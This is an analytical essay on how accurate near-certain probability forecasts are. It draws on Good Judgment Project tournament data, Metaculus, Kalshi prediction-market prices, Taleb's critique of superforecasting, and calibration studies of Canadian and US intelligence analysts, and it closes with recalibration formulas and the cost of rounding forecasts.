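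IARPA, which sponsored the tournament, aimed for questions about events with a chance between 10% and 90%, because it considered anything outside that range too easy. Most of the extreme forecasts in the data are therefore about events that had looked uncertain to whoever wrote the question.

Moore and colleagues measured each forecaster's confidence as the probability she gave to the outcome she thought most likely. A forecast of 5% for a coup counts as 95% confidence that there won't be one, so the results combine low and high probabilities. On average, forecasters were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time. This makes them overconfident by 2.1 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives 3%. Both figures are much smaller than the 9 points that a review of earlier studies found.

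The most confident forecasts did worse. Outcomes given 95% happened 90% of the time, so forecasters were wrong twice as often as they expected. Forecasts of 100% made up 7.8% of the total, or roughly 38,600 forecasts, and only 84% of them came true. About 6,200 were wrong, and any one of those would have given its forecaster an infinite log score.

Forecasts above 95% were generally no more accurate than those between 86% and 95%, and people who said 100% were right less often than people who said 95%. Random error explains some of this, because a forecast of 100% can only err by being too high. But it can't explain why people who said 100% were right less often unless some of them were doing something different from the rest. One clue is that extreme forecasts were least accurate early in a question's life. Moore and colleagues compare the people who made them to baseball players who swing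 for a home run and risk a strikeout.

### Training, teams and experience

GJP randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive either an hour of probability training or no training. The training warned against overconfidence and taught forecasters to start their estimates from how often similar events had happened.

| | Average confidence | Right | Overconfidence (points) |
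|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training mostly reduced confidence, while teamwork mostly raised accuracy. The effect of the one-hour training course lasted the whole forecasting year. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that the training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over all four years of the tournament.

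However, the drop in accuracy for forecasts near 100% appeared in all four groups. Even if an organization trains its forecasters, puts them in teams, and measures average overconfidence of less than a point, it could still be wrong to rely on the forecasts they consider certain.

Forecasters in their third year were about as well calibrated as those in their first, and people who rated themselves experts on a question were no better calibrated than people who didn't. Moore and colleagues contrast their results with Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, which found average overconfidence of 12 points. Overconfidence was over 20 points for experts making long-term forecasts in their own fields, and about 3 points for short-term forecasts outside their fields. GJP's good calibration may therefore be due in large part to regular feedback and questions that closed within months, neither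 of which is available for a forecast about 2100.

### What superforecasters' scores show

Moore and colleagues left the superforecasters out of their data. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports average Brier scores of 0.189 for untrained individuals, 0.136 for trained teams and 0.093 for superforecasters. The superforecasters' median was 0.032, so a minority of bad scores must account for much of their average.

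Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept the title from one year to the next, so their success wasn't mainly luck. He also reports that they were more accurate looking 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were looking 100 days ahead.

But a low Brier score is little evidence of accuracy near 0 and 1. Kokotajlo calculates that somebody who always said 93%, and was right 93% of the time, would have scored about as well as the best superforecasters. A forecaster could therefore reach the top of the tournament without making any extreme forecasts. Rounding hurt superforecasters' scores more than anybody else's, which is some evidence that their finer distinctions carried information. It is reasonable to trust a superforecaster's 95% more than an ordinary forecaster's, but the Brier score is little help in deciding how much more to trust her 99.9%, because a forecast of 99.9%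 scores almost the same as one of 99%.

### Forecasts made when the answer is nearly known

Many extreme forecasts are also easy. Suppose a president has a 10% chance of leaving office within 100 days, spread evenly over the period. If he is still in office with 49 days left, the chance has fallen to 5%, and with nine days left it is below 1%. A forecaster could make these forecasts just by looking at the calendar, and she would be perfectly calibrated throughout.

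GJP scored forecasts for every day they stood, so the days just before a question closed count too. Moore and colleagues found that the number of confident forecasts grew as closing dates approached, but they plot this growth without stating the share. The average Brier score was 0.14 in a question's last week and 0.10 on its last day. Confidence rose about as fast as accuracy, as it should for good forecasters. But the accuracy of 1% forecasts made days before a question closes is very weak evidence of how accurate 1% forecasts about the next year would be.

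Forecasts drift to 1% or 99% once the answer becomes obvious. The remedy is to score each question once, at a fixed early point. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* does this for Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction. It uses the forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life, partly to avoid this drift. The drawback is that fewer predictions have been made by then. The median AI question had only 12, compared with 39 for other questions.

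Timing is also a likely reason that published scores for the same site can differ. A commenter on *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* found an average Brier score of 0.092 on Metaculus's own page for what seemed to be the same questions, while the post had reported 0.126.

### How far Metaculus's record reaches

Metaculus groups forecasts into bins, such as 1% to 5%, and plots how often the events in each bin happened. Its early *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) found that the site's better forecasters were well calibrated at low probabilities but gave probabilities that were too high at the top of the scale. The plot covered only 48 questions. If half of them had been in the lowest bin and none of those events had happened, the upper bound on the true rate would still have been 12%.

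*Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* also has too few questions. It examines 64 yes/no questions about AI and concludes that they are not enough to show whether the community prediction is well calibrated. Metaculus drew intervals around the observed rates that should contain the true value half the time, and about half of them included the forecast. One would expect this from a well-calibrated site, but many badly calibrated sites would get the same result. Even if 32 of the 64 questions had been forecast at 1% and none of the events had happened, the true rate could still be 9%.

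### Market prices near 0 and 1

Prediction markets produce far more data at the extremes. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 5 cents looks like a 5% probability. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the US, from its opening in 2021 to April 2025. Their data included final outcomes for 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events and prices from the last ten days of trading. Counting both sides of each trade gave 313,972 prices, about two-thirds of which were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents.

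Kalshi's prices were good forecasts overall and became more accurate as markets neared their close, but low-priced contracts won less often than their prices implied. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while those who bought contracts above 70 cents made a small profit even after fees. Economists call this pattern the favorite-longshot bias.

Bürgi and colleagues fitted a straight line to the difference between outcome and price, which gave an average profit of −1.736 + 0.034P cents on a contract priced at P cents. By this formula, contracts priced at 5 cents won about 3.4% of the time and contracts priced at 95 cents about 96.5%. The formula gives a negative probability at 1 cent, so it is unsuitable for correcting the lowest prices.

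Kalshi's prices should have been more extreme, whereas GJP's individual forecasters should have been less extreme, since they were right 90% of the time when they said 95%. Correcting a 95% forecast therefore means lowering it if it comes from an individual forecaster and raising it if it comes from Kalshi.

Several things can keep a price away from 0 or 1 even when traders know better.

Fees are the simplest explanation for the bias on Kalshi, but they can't explain it by themselves, because cheap contracts lost money before fees too. In the period studied, Kalshi charged $0.07 × P(1−P) per contract to takers, the traders who accept an offer, and nothing to makers, the traders who post one. At 5 cents and at 95 cents the fee is about a third of a cent. This is nearly 7% of the cheap contract's price but under 0.4% of the expensive one's, so fees make long shots a worse buy even if their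 prices are accurate. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* shows that a fee charged equally on both sides leaves the price at the true probability in a simple model, while a fee on winnings generally doesn't.

Fees make the bias less profitable to correct. A trader who thinks a 5-cent contract has a 3.4% chance of paying out can buy the opposite side for 95 cents. Her expected return after the fee is about 1.3%, and she will lose her whole stake about once in 29 tries.

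The longer a contract ties up traders' money, the more this affects its price. If an event a year away has a 1% chance and money earns 5% elsewhere, a contract that pays $1 if the event doesn't happen is worth 0.99/1.05, or 94.3 cents. Nobody who believes the 1% has a reason to pay more, so the price of the unlikely event doesn't fall below 5.7 cents. If the chance were 0.1%, the price wouldn't fall below 4.9 cents. A tenfold difference in risk therefore changes the price by less than a cent, unless the market pays interest on deposits.

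Bürgi and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Page and Clemen, which found that long shots on InTrade, an earlier market, were overpriced well before closing but that prices close to the end showed no significant error. On Kalshi, the bias was still present in the last ten days, when interest at 5% would add only about a tenth of a cent, so something besides interest must contribute to it.

The remaining explanation is that some people want long shots or overestimate their chances. Takers lost 31% per contract on average and makers lost 10%, and takers bought most of the contracts priced at 10 cents or less. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce the pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities. This fits the evidence that people give rare events too much weight when asked about them. The model doesn't prove that traders overestimate small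 probabilities, because someone who enjoys a cheap bet would pay the same price.

The bias was strongest in the fifth of contracts with the least trading, but it also appeared in the rest, where it was about the same whatever the volume. It was weaker in early 2025 than in 2024, and Whelan, in *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future*, expects both the biases and the fees to decline. Even without the bias, an event with a 0.1% chance could not have traded at its true probability, because Kalshi's prices in this period moved in whole cents from 1 to 99.

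### Taleb's objection

None of this evidence covers the probabilities that matter most for catastrophes, and Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, thinks more of it wouldn't help. In 2022 he and his coauthors called superforecasting a "masquerade". They objected to using "sports-like" tournaments to estimate survival functions, which give the probability that a loss exceeds each possible size. They argued instead for extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest events.

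Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance that a war will kill more than 10,000 people, and her 2% forecasts on similar questions have been well calibrated for years. The chance that the war kills more than a million still depends on how fast the probability falls as the death toll rises. In a power law, a common model for such losses, making the toll 100 times larger divides the probability by 100^α, where a larger α means a thinner tail.

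| Tail exponent α | Chance of more than 10,000 deaths | Chance of more than 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 2% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 0.002% |

A yes/no record at 10,000 deaths would look the same in all three rows, although the danger of the largest wars differs a hundredfold.

In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that estimating such tails was never their program's goal. On more than 400 of IARPA's short-term questions, GJP's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors and the official control group. They compare Taleb's complaint to dismissing scientists who improve eyesight by 30% because people still can't spot predators miles away. Better short-term forecasts can also provide early warning. They ask what a prudent US president would have done in the fall of 2019 if briefings had raised his probability of a pandemic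 from 1% to 10%.

They concede, however, that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events get rarer, and that nobody knew at what point it disappeared, because no one had tested their selection and training on tail risks. They also agree that estimating tails would require forecasts of the whole range of outcomes and a score such as the log score.

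Their best counterargument is that the alternative also requires judgments about small probabilities. Taleb and his coauthors would take precautions against systemic risks but not against frivolous ones, so somebody has to tell the two apart. Opponents of genetically modified crops and of the Large Hadron Collider have both described catastrophic worst cases. Deciding that one of these is too improbable to act on is such a judgment, whether or not anyone writes down the number.

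Both sides are largely right. Taleb's objection shows that winning the tournament isn't enough reason to trust the superforecasters' 0.02%, but it doesn't show that their 0.02% is worse than the unstated guess that would replace it.

### From 2% to 0.02%

Using a forecaster's good record at 2% to support a claim at 0.02% means extrapolating further, in log odds, than the whole distance over which the record has tested the forecaster. The distance from 50% to 2% is 3.9, while the distance from 2% to 0.02% is 4.6.

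Rare mistakes in reasoning are the main danger to the accuracy of near-certain forecasts. Suppose a forecaster misunderstands one question in 50, and the events in those questions happen 5% of the time regardless of her forecast. Events she gives a 2% chance would then happen 2.06% of the time, which no realistic track record could distinguish from 2%. Events she gives a 0.02% chance would happen 0.12% of the time, six times as often as she forecast, and most of them would be in questions she misunderstood.

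So a good record at 2% is evidence that the forecaster can recognize unlikely events, and it makes "probably below a few percent" believable for similar questions over similar periods. It gives little support to a forecast of 0.02%, which is a hundred times lower. A forecast that low needs separate evidence, such as a count over many comparable cases or a breakdown into steps whose probabilities are each within the tested range. Without such evidence, a reader should take 0.02% to mean that the risk is very low and allow for the true figure being ten times higher.

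## How accurate near-certain judgments are in intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts routinely tell governments that an invasion is very unlikely or that a regime will almost certainly survive. Few agencies check how often such judgments are right. Two large studies have, and their results call for opposite corrections. Readers should treat a "90%" judgment as about 99% if it comes from the Canadian analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied, but as about 60% if it comes from the national security officials whom Jeffrey Friedman surveyed for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*.

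### Forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports

The 15 Canadian analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for a unit that advises the Privy Council Office and other senior parts of the government. *Canadian Perspectives* (Mandel, 2009) explains that they had to settle on a number before choosing a phrase to match it; policymakers saw only the phrase.

Of the 1,514 forecasts, 94% were on the right side of 50%, and the average Brier score was 0.074. The events weren't rare enough to make such a low score easy to get, since always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.240 (the base-rate variance). Relative to that baseline, discrimination lowered the analysts' score by 0.182, and miscalibration raised it by only 0.016.

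Most of that miscalibration was underconfidence, which averaged 7.6 percentage points. Roughly speaking, the analysts were 86% sure and right 94% of the time.

The record leaves out about 16% of the forecasts because the analyst had written something like "could" or "might" instead of a number, and about 20% of those with numbers because their outcomes were too ambiguous to score. Mandel and Barnes tested whether these omissions made the analysts look more accurate than they were. The Brier score rose to 0.097 when they counted the vague forecasts as 50%, and to 0.090 when they gave the ambiguous outcomes partial values, but both scores are still good.

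For extreme probabilities, the main limitation is the unit's scale, which allowed only 0, 1, 2.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.5, 9 and 10 out of 10. An analyst who believed that a coup had a 2% chance had to write either 0 or 1 out of 10, so the study can't show whether analysts can tell 2% from 0.2%. The outcomes are also too uncertain to show this. The two experts who coded them agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both coded, so coding errors could easily outnumber real surprises among forecasts near 0.

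### The survey of national security officials

Friedman ran his surveys between 2015 and 2023 at four institutions that train officers and civilian officials, including the NATO Defense College and the US National War College. The 1,894 participants each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, making 63,130 judgments in total. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. About 2,500 of the judgments were forecasts, and participants were even more overconfident on those, although the questions may have been harder.

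| Judgment | Share of statements that were true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% |
| "Remote" | 12% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |

Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were barely more likely to be true than those they gave 80%. Officials answered 0% or 100% on 6,835 occasions and were wrong more than a quarter of the time. By comparison, the Good Judgment Project's forecasts of 100% were wrong 16% of the time.

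The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of participants did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Participants had some knowledge, since they gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, but their overconfidence hurt their scores more than this knowledge helped. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

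The errors were also larger for high probabilities. Answers of 90% were 33 points too high, while answers of 10% were 22 points too low. The wording of the statements could have caused this, so Friedman reversed it for some officials. For example, he asked some whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010 and others whether ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Since both can't be true, the average answers to the two versions should add up to no more than 100%. Across 280 such questions, the total averaged 110%, and it was above 100% for 244 of them.

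Random error doesn't explain this, because in Costello and Watts's model of misread memories, the errors on a statement and its opposite cancel out. The officials seem to have tended to believe whatever statement was in front of them. If so, an official may give a regime's collapse a higher probability when asked whether it will collapse than when asked whether it will survive.

The last two rows of the table come from 13,480 judgments in which officials chose a phrase from an official US list instead of a number. "Almost certain" statements were false 32% of the time, while "remote" ones were true 12% of the time, even though the two phrases express equal confidence in opposite directions. Officials were therefore overconfident even when they didn't have to use unfamiliar percentages.

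Friedman also tested a two-minute training exercise. Before starting, 689 randomly chosen officials read that earlier participants had been overconfident and saw a graph of the results. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 officials who didn't get the warning. This is a good improvement for two minutes of training, but the trained officials would still have done better by answering 50% to every question. About 91% of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers, so the training seems to have made people more cautious without making them much better at recognizing which of their beliefs were true.

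### Why the two results differ

One analyst drafted each Canadian forecast, a manager reviewed it, and other experts often commented before it went out. Friedman's officials answered alone and quickly, and he accepts that his data measure their intuitions, not the judgments that agencies deliver. He thinks the intuitions still matter because first impressions influence later analysis and officials often have to decide before anyone can do that analysis.

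The analysts also had more control than the officials over what they forecast. An analyst who writes that a ceasefire will hold until spring usually has grounds to believe it, because if she has no idea, she can leave it out or write that the ceasefire "might" hold. The officials had to give a number even when they didn't know the answer, such as which group killed more civilians.

This kind of selection can make an overconfident analyst look underconfident. Suppose an analyst is right 95% of the time on half of all questions and 55% on the other half, and always says she is 85% sure. If her reports cover only the questions she is good at, she will look underconfident by 10 points. If a survey asks her all the questions, she will be right 75% of the time and look overconfident by 10 points.

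Mandel and Barnes doubt that easy questions explain their result. In most experiments, people are more overconfident on harder questions, but the analysts in their study were more underconfident on harder questions (by a median of 10.6 points) than on easier ones (4.4 points). Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them after translating the verbal probabilities into numbers. The forecasts were again accurate and underconfident, and those in the reports' key judgments were as good as the rest.

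The follow-up also analyzed forecasts of 5% or less and 95% or more separately. If easy topics explained the good record, these forecasts should have discriminated best, since analysts are surest when a question is easy. Instead, they discriminated less well than the others and were no better calibrated. This is decent evidence against that explanation, but it also suggests that the unit's overall record may overstate the quality of its most confident forecasts.

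But an analyst can work on a hard topic and still choose which statements to make about it. The follow-up also couldn't score 1,609 forecasts, 44% of the total, so the scored ones may be a heavily selected sample. Even if all the unscored forecasts had been 50%, the whole set would still have been much better than guesswork, but that doesn't show whether the analysts would look underconfident on questions written by someone else.

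Mandel and Barnes favor accountability as the explanation for the underconfidence. Analysts have to defend their forecasts to skeptical managers and policymakers, and they know that mistakes can have serious consequences. Underconfidence was greater on subjects that mattered more to policymakers (a median of 7.1 points, against 4.4 for those that mattered less), as one would expect if analysts were protecting themselves.

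Accountability may contribute to underconfidence, but people can be underconfident without it. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian analysts on the populations of large cities. The analysts judged whether statements such as "New York has more people than Tokyo" were true and said how sure they were. They also gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Kelly and Mandel expected overconfidence because nobody's career depended on the answers. The analysts were overconfident on the ranges, which were far too narrow, but underconfident on the true/false statements.

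Analysts are therefore not uniformly overconfident or underconfident. Question format matters, but it can't fully explain the results, because Friedman's questions were also about whether statements were true, and his officials were very overconfident. Friedman's questions were probably harder. Kelly and Mandel's analysts got 80% of their true/false answers right before training, whereas Friedman's officials were right only 57% of the time even on statements they gave a 90% chance. Difficulty depends on who picks the questions, so selection probably explains much of the difference between the Canadian reports and Friedman's survey, although no study has cleanly separated its effect from those of review and accountability.

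The 70 analysts then took a commercial calibration course lasting three to four hours, which made them less confident on both tasks. Their ranges improved greatly, but they became more underconfident on the true/false statements. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Friedman's two-minute warning probably worked in much the same way, so it might well have made the Canadian unit's forecasts worse. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, which Mandel and Philip Tetlock published in 2018, similarly criticizes agencies that warn all their analysts against overconfidence without measuring which way they err.

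### American reports with questions from outsiders

One way to separate the effects of review and selection is to have someone other than the analysts choose the questions for carefully reviewed reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018) came close to this in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*. They took 41 US reports, each reflecting the consensus of leading experts from several agencies, and turned passages in them into 99 questions with definite outcomes. For example, if a report said that one group could confront another's militia, the question might be whether fighting between them would kill at least 100 people in a week before a certain date.

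The reports rarely gave numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated what probability each report implied.

| Implied probability | Questions | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| 20–40% | 29 | 1 (3%) |
| 40–60% | 22 | 2 (9%) |
| 60–80% | 24 | 8 (33%) |
| 80–100% | 5 | 3 (60%) |

These forecasts were much worse calibrated than the Canadian ones, with a calibration index (the miscalibration term of the Brier score) of 0.097 instead of 0.016. In the middle of the table, the reports strongly overstated the chance that something would happen, as Friedman's officials did. Of the 19 events with an implied probability of 0–20%, 4 happened. That is more than the forecasts suggested, but it is compatible with any true rate from about 6% to 46%. Only five questions had an implied probability of 80–100%. Stastny and Lehner suspect that their questions were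 unusually hard.

In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, Mandel (2019) objects that the study partly measured the five readers' own judgment. They had given their own forecasts before estimating what each report implied, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.52. Readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also attributed more accurate forecasts to the reports. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their estimates of what the report implied differed by 50 percentage points or more, which is too much disagreement to score the report's forecast.

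So the study gives some support to the idea that a good record depends on who writes the questions, but it is weak evidence about the report writers' calibration. Its questions were also more specific than the reports, so a report could be right that violence was likely and still fail on a question about 100 deaths in a week.

### Recalibrating the Canadian forecasts

If an agency knows that its forecasts are consistently underconfident, it can correct them before anyone reads them. Mandel and Barnes tried this with a formula that turns a forecast f into a new forecast t:

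t = f^a / (f^a + (1−f)^a)

The effect is easier to see in log odds. Dividing t by 1−t gives (f/(1−f))^a, so the new odds are the old odds raised to the power a, and

log odds of t = a × log odds of f

Setting *a* to 1 leaves forecasts unchanged, while larger values move them away from 50% and smaller values move them toward it. Mandel and Barnes tried values from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.1 and found that 2.2 gave the best calibration. A forecast of 10% has log odds of −2.20, and multiplying them by 2.2 gives −4.83, or a probability of 0.8%.

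The unit had no way to write 0.8%, so Mandel and Barnes then moved each result to the nearest value on its scale.

| Original forecast | After the formula | On the unit's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.8% | 0 |
| 25% | 8.2% | 10% |
| 40% | 29% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 71% | 75% |
| 75% | 92% | 90% |
| 90% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The formula cut the calibration index from 0.016 to 0.0018. Taking square roots gives a typical gap between forecasts and frequencies of 12.7 percentage points before the correction and 4.2 after it. Moving the results onto the unit's scale raised the gap only slightly, to 4.6 points. The formula doesn't affect discrimination, because equal forecasts stay equal and the rest keep their order. Better calibration alone would lower the average Brier score from 0.074 to about 0.060.

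These figures are somewhat optimistic because Mandel and Barnes chose the value of a using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement. They also advise other agencies not to copy the correction without studying their own records. For example, setting a to 2.2 would turn the 90% judgments of Friedman's officials into 99.2%, although only 57% of those statements were true. Correcting the officials' answers would need an a of about 0.13 at 90% and 0.34 at 10%, so no single value would fit both ends. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, likewise say that recalibration must respond to the direction and size of the bias.

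The formula can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. If an analyst gives three possible successors to a president 50%, 25% and 25%, the corrected numbers are 50%, 8.2% and 8.2%, which total only 66%. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, report a mathematical result that casts doubt on whether calibration curves can be a basis for recalibration at all. Han and Budescu's method at least adjusts the whole set of probabilities together instead of each one separately.

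Correcting the agency's forecasts can cause another problem if policymakers already adjust for its caution. Someone who reads its 10% as 0.8% may keep making the same adjustment after the agency starts correcting its forecasts. An original 10% is then corrected twice and becomes about 1 in 40,000.

### When the corrected forecast is about a war

One of the unit's forecasts gave a 1/10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Recalibration would have changed this to 0, which might be good on average but terrible in this case.

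Replacing 10% with 0 improves calibration whenever fewer than 5% of such events happen, because the true rate is then closer to 0 than to 10%. Suppose that 450 of the unit's forecasts were changed to 0 and that 3% of those events happened. About 13 or 14 events would then have happened shortly after policymakers read that they were impossible. These errors would add less than 0.0003 to the calibration index, so the correction would still look like a success. Under the log score, a single such error would make the unit's average infinitely bad.

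Like the Brier score, the index barely distinguishes a true rate of 0.8% from one of 3%, which is a weakness when it is used to choose a. Errors on forecasts of 25%, 40%, 60% and 75% can be much larger and can strongly influence the value of a, which then determines how the forecasts of 10% are adjusted.

The average also hides differences between forecasts with the same stated probability. Suppose an agency makes 100 forecasts of 10%. In 95 of them, the analysts are being cautious about routine matters, and the true chance is 0.5%. The other five are about possible wars, each with a true chance of 10%. The average true chance is just under 1%, so the formula's 0.8% looks accurate for the group, but it understates the risk of each war by a factor of more than 12.

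Nothing in the Canadian data shows that this happened. Forecasts on more important subjects were more underconfident than others, which suggests that they needed a larger correction. But subjects were sorted into only two categories of importance, and the "more important" one covered much more than possible wars. The unit would have needed hundreds of war forecasts to learn whether wars it gave a 1/10 chance happened closer to 1% or 10% of the time.

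Overestimating and underestimating the chance of an event also have unequal costs. Suppose evacuating an embassy costs $2 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million if war broke out. Evacuation is worthwhile if the chance of war is above 2%, so the government would evacuate at the analyst's 10% but not at 0.8% or 0. If the analyst was right, staying would lose $10 million on average, $8 million more than evacuating. If the true chance was 0.8%, evacuating would waste only $1.2 million on average. Mandel and Barnes themselves think that overconfidence usually does more harm than underconfidence in intelligence work.

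An agency could add values such as 1% and 3% to its scale so that a corrected forecast never has to become 0. If an analyst gave a possible war a 10% chance, the agency could also show policymakers that original number next to the corrected one and explain how many past forecasts the correction is based on. Policymakers could then see that the lower number comes from how the agency's other forecasts turned out, not from new evidence that the war is less likely.

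## What rounding costs

Many forecasters have to round, as the Canadian analysts did, because a form accepts only certain numbers or their agency wants a phrase instead of a number. The loss from rounding can be trivial or ruinous, depending on the scoring rule and how people use the forecast.

### The cost of reporting the wrong number

Suppose the right probability of an event is p and a forecaster reports a rounded value r. Rounding then adds (r−p)² to her expected Brier score, which follows from the proof that the score is proper.

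For the log score, subtracting the expected penalty for reporting p from the expected penalty for reporting r gives the cost of rounding:

log cost = p ln(p/r) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−r))

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

| Right probability | Reported | Brier cost | Log cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.1% | 0.000081 | 0.00016 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
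| 1% | 0 | 0.0001 | infinite |

The first three rows all move the forecast by 0.9 percentage points, so they carry the same penalty under the Brier score. Under the log score, understating a 1% risk tenfold carries twice the penalty of overstating a 0.1% risk tenfold, and almost 90 times the penalty of the error at 50%.

The two tenfold errors differ because the score penalizes surprises so heavily. Over 100 questions with a true probability of 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% gains 0.009 on each of the 99 where nothing happens, or about 0.9 in total, but loses 2.3 on the one where the event occurs. Over 1,000 questions with a true probability of 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% loses 0.009 on each of the 999 where nothing happens, or about 9 in total, and gains 2.3 on the other one. The second forecaster loses more in total but less per question, because her loss is spread over ten times as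 many questions.

For small errors, the log penalty is approximately (r−p)²/(2p(1−p)), so the same error in percentage points carries a penalty about 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%.

Both formulas assume that the unrounded number was right. If it was wrong, rounding improves the expected Brier score whenever it moves the forecast closer to the true frequency. Whether rounding makes real forecasters less accurate therefore has to be tested with data.

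### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

The best data come from GJP. Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes/no questions by 1,832 people, each of whom had made at least 25 forecasts in a tournament year. They divided the probability scale into categories, rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its category, and recalculated the Brier scores. With three equal categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. Because forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together, they calculated the percentage change in the average score on each question and took the mean and median across questions.

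They chose the numbers of categories to match practices in American intelligence reports. Two categories correspond to phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that a statement is probably true. Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence. Many analysts seem to use confidence to mean probability, although it is supposed to describe how good the evidence is. A 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US election printed a scale of seven equal categories, but its key judgments gave confidence levels and used none of the scale's terms.

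The current official scale comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). It also has seven categories, but the outermost two cover only 1–5% and 95–99%.

| Scale | All forecasters, mean loss | All forecasters, median loss | Superforecasters, mean loss | Superforecasters, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |
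| Three categories | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Directive 203 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |

Two or three categories are clearly too few for any forecaster. Even untrained people working alone, the least accurate group, did 15% worse on average when their forecasts were rounded to two categories.

The evidence that rounding hurts ordinary forecasters is weaker with seven equal categories. The mean loss of 1.9% is not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the median loss is. Untrained individuals lost only 0.5% on average. Superforecasters lost much more, so an agency that imposes such a scale reduces the accuracy of its best forecasts the most.

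The last two rows of the table both use seven categories, yet the superforecasters' mean loss falls from 40.4% to 6.1% when the outer categories are narrower. However, in an earlier draft with 288 questions, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), rounding to the Directive 203 scale made scores worse on 72% of questions, compared with 68% for equal categories. Narrowing the end categories widens the ones in between, so losses became slightly more common even though they were smaller on average.

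Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal categories to which a person's forecasts could be rounded without making their scores significantly worse. The average for superforecasters was 11.3. Among otherwise similar forecasters, those who had the hour of probability training averaged about 0.65 more categories than those who did not, and those who worked in teams averaged about half a category more than those who worked alone. Education, numeracy and scores on reasoning tests made no detectable difference. These results are encouraging for agencies because training analysts is easier than replacing them.

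Forecasters often rounded their own forecasts. In the same data, 49% of forecasts were multiples of ten percentage points, 25% were other multiples of five, and the remaining 26% were neither. The multiples of ten include forecasts of exactly 0 or 100%, which were 19% of the total, so only about 30% of forecasts were round tens from 10% to 90%. Like the older Americans in the Health and Retirement Study, GJP's forecasters were especially likely to use finer numbers near zero.

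A round number may also indicate that the forecaster is uncertain. McMahon, Petersen and Rholes (2026), in *Rounding Up*, studied more than 17,000 paid forecasts of inflation and found that people rounded more when they were more uncertain. If the same is true of probabilities, a forecaster who says 10% is probably less sure of her number than one who says 11%, and rounding both to 10% afterwards removes that information.

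### The ends of the scale

Friedman and colleagues calculated the losses separately for each of the seven equal categories. The outermost categories run from 0 to 14% and from 86% to 100%, so they include many forecasts that are not extreme by the usual cutoffs of 5% and 95%. The results are the same at both ends, because a 10% forecast that something will happen is also a 90% forecast that it won't.

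| Original forecast | All, mean loss | All, median loss | Superforecasters, mean loss | Superforecasters, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14% or 86–100% | 3.4% | −0.5% | 85.8% | 32.2% |
| 15–28% or 72–85% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| 29–42% or 57–71% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 7.0% | 4.1% |
| 43–56% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

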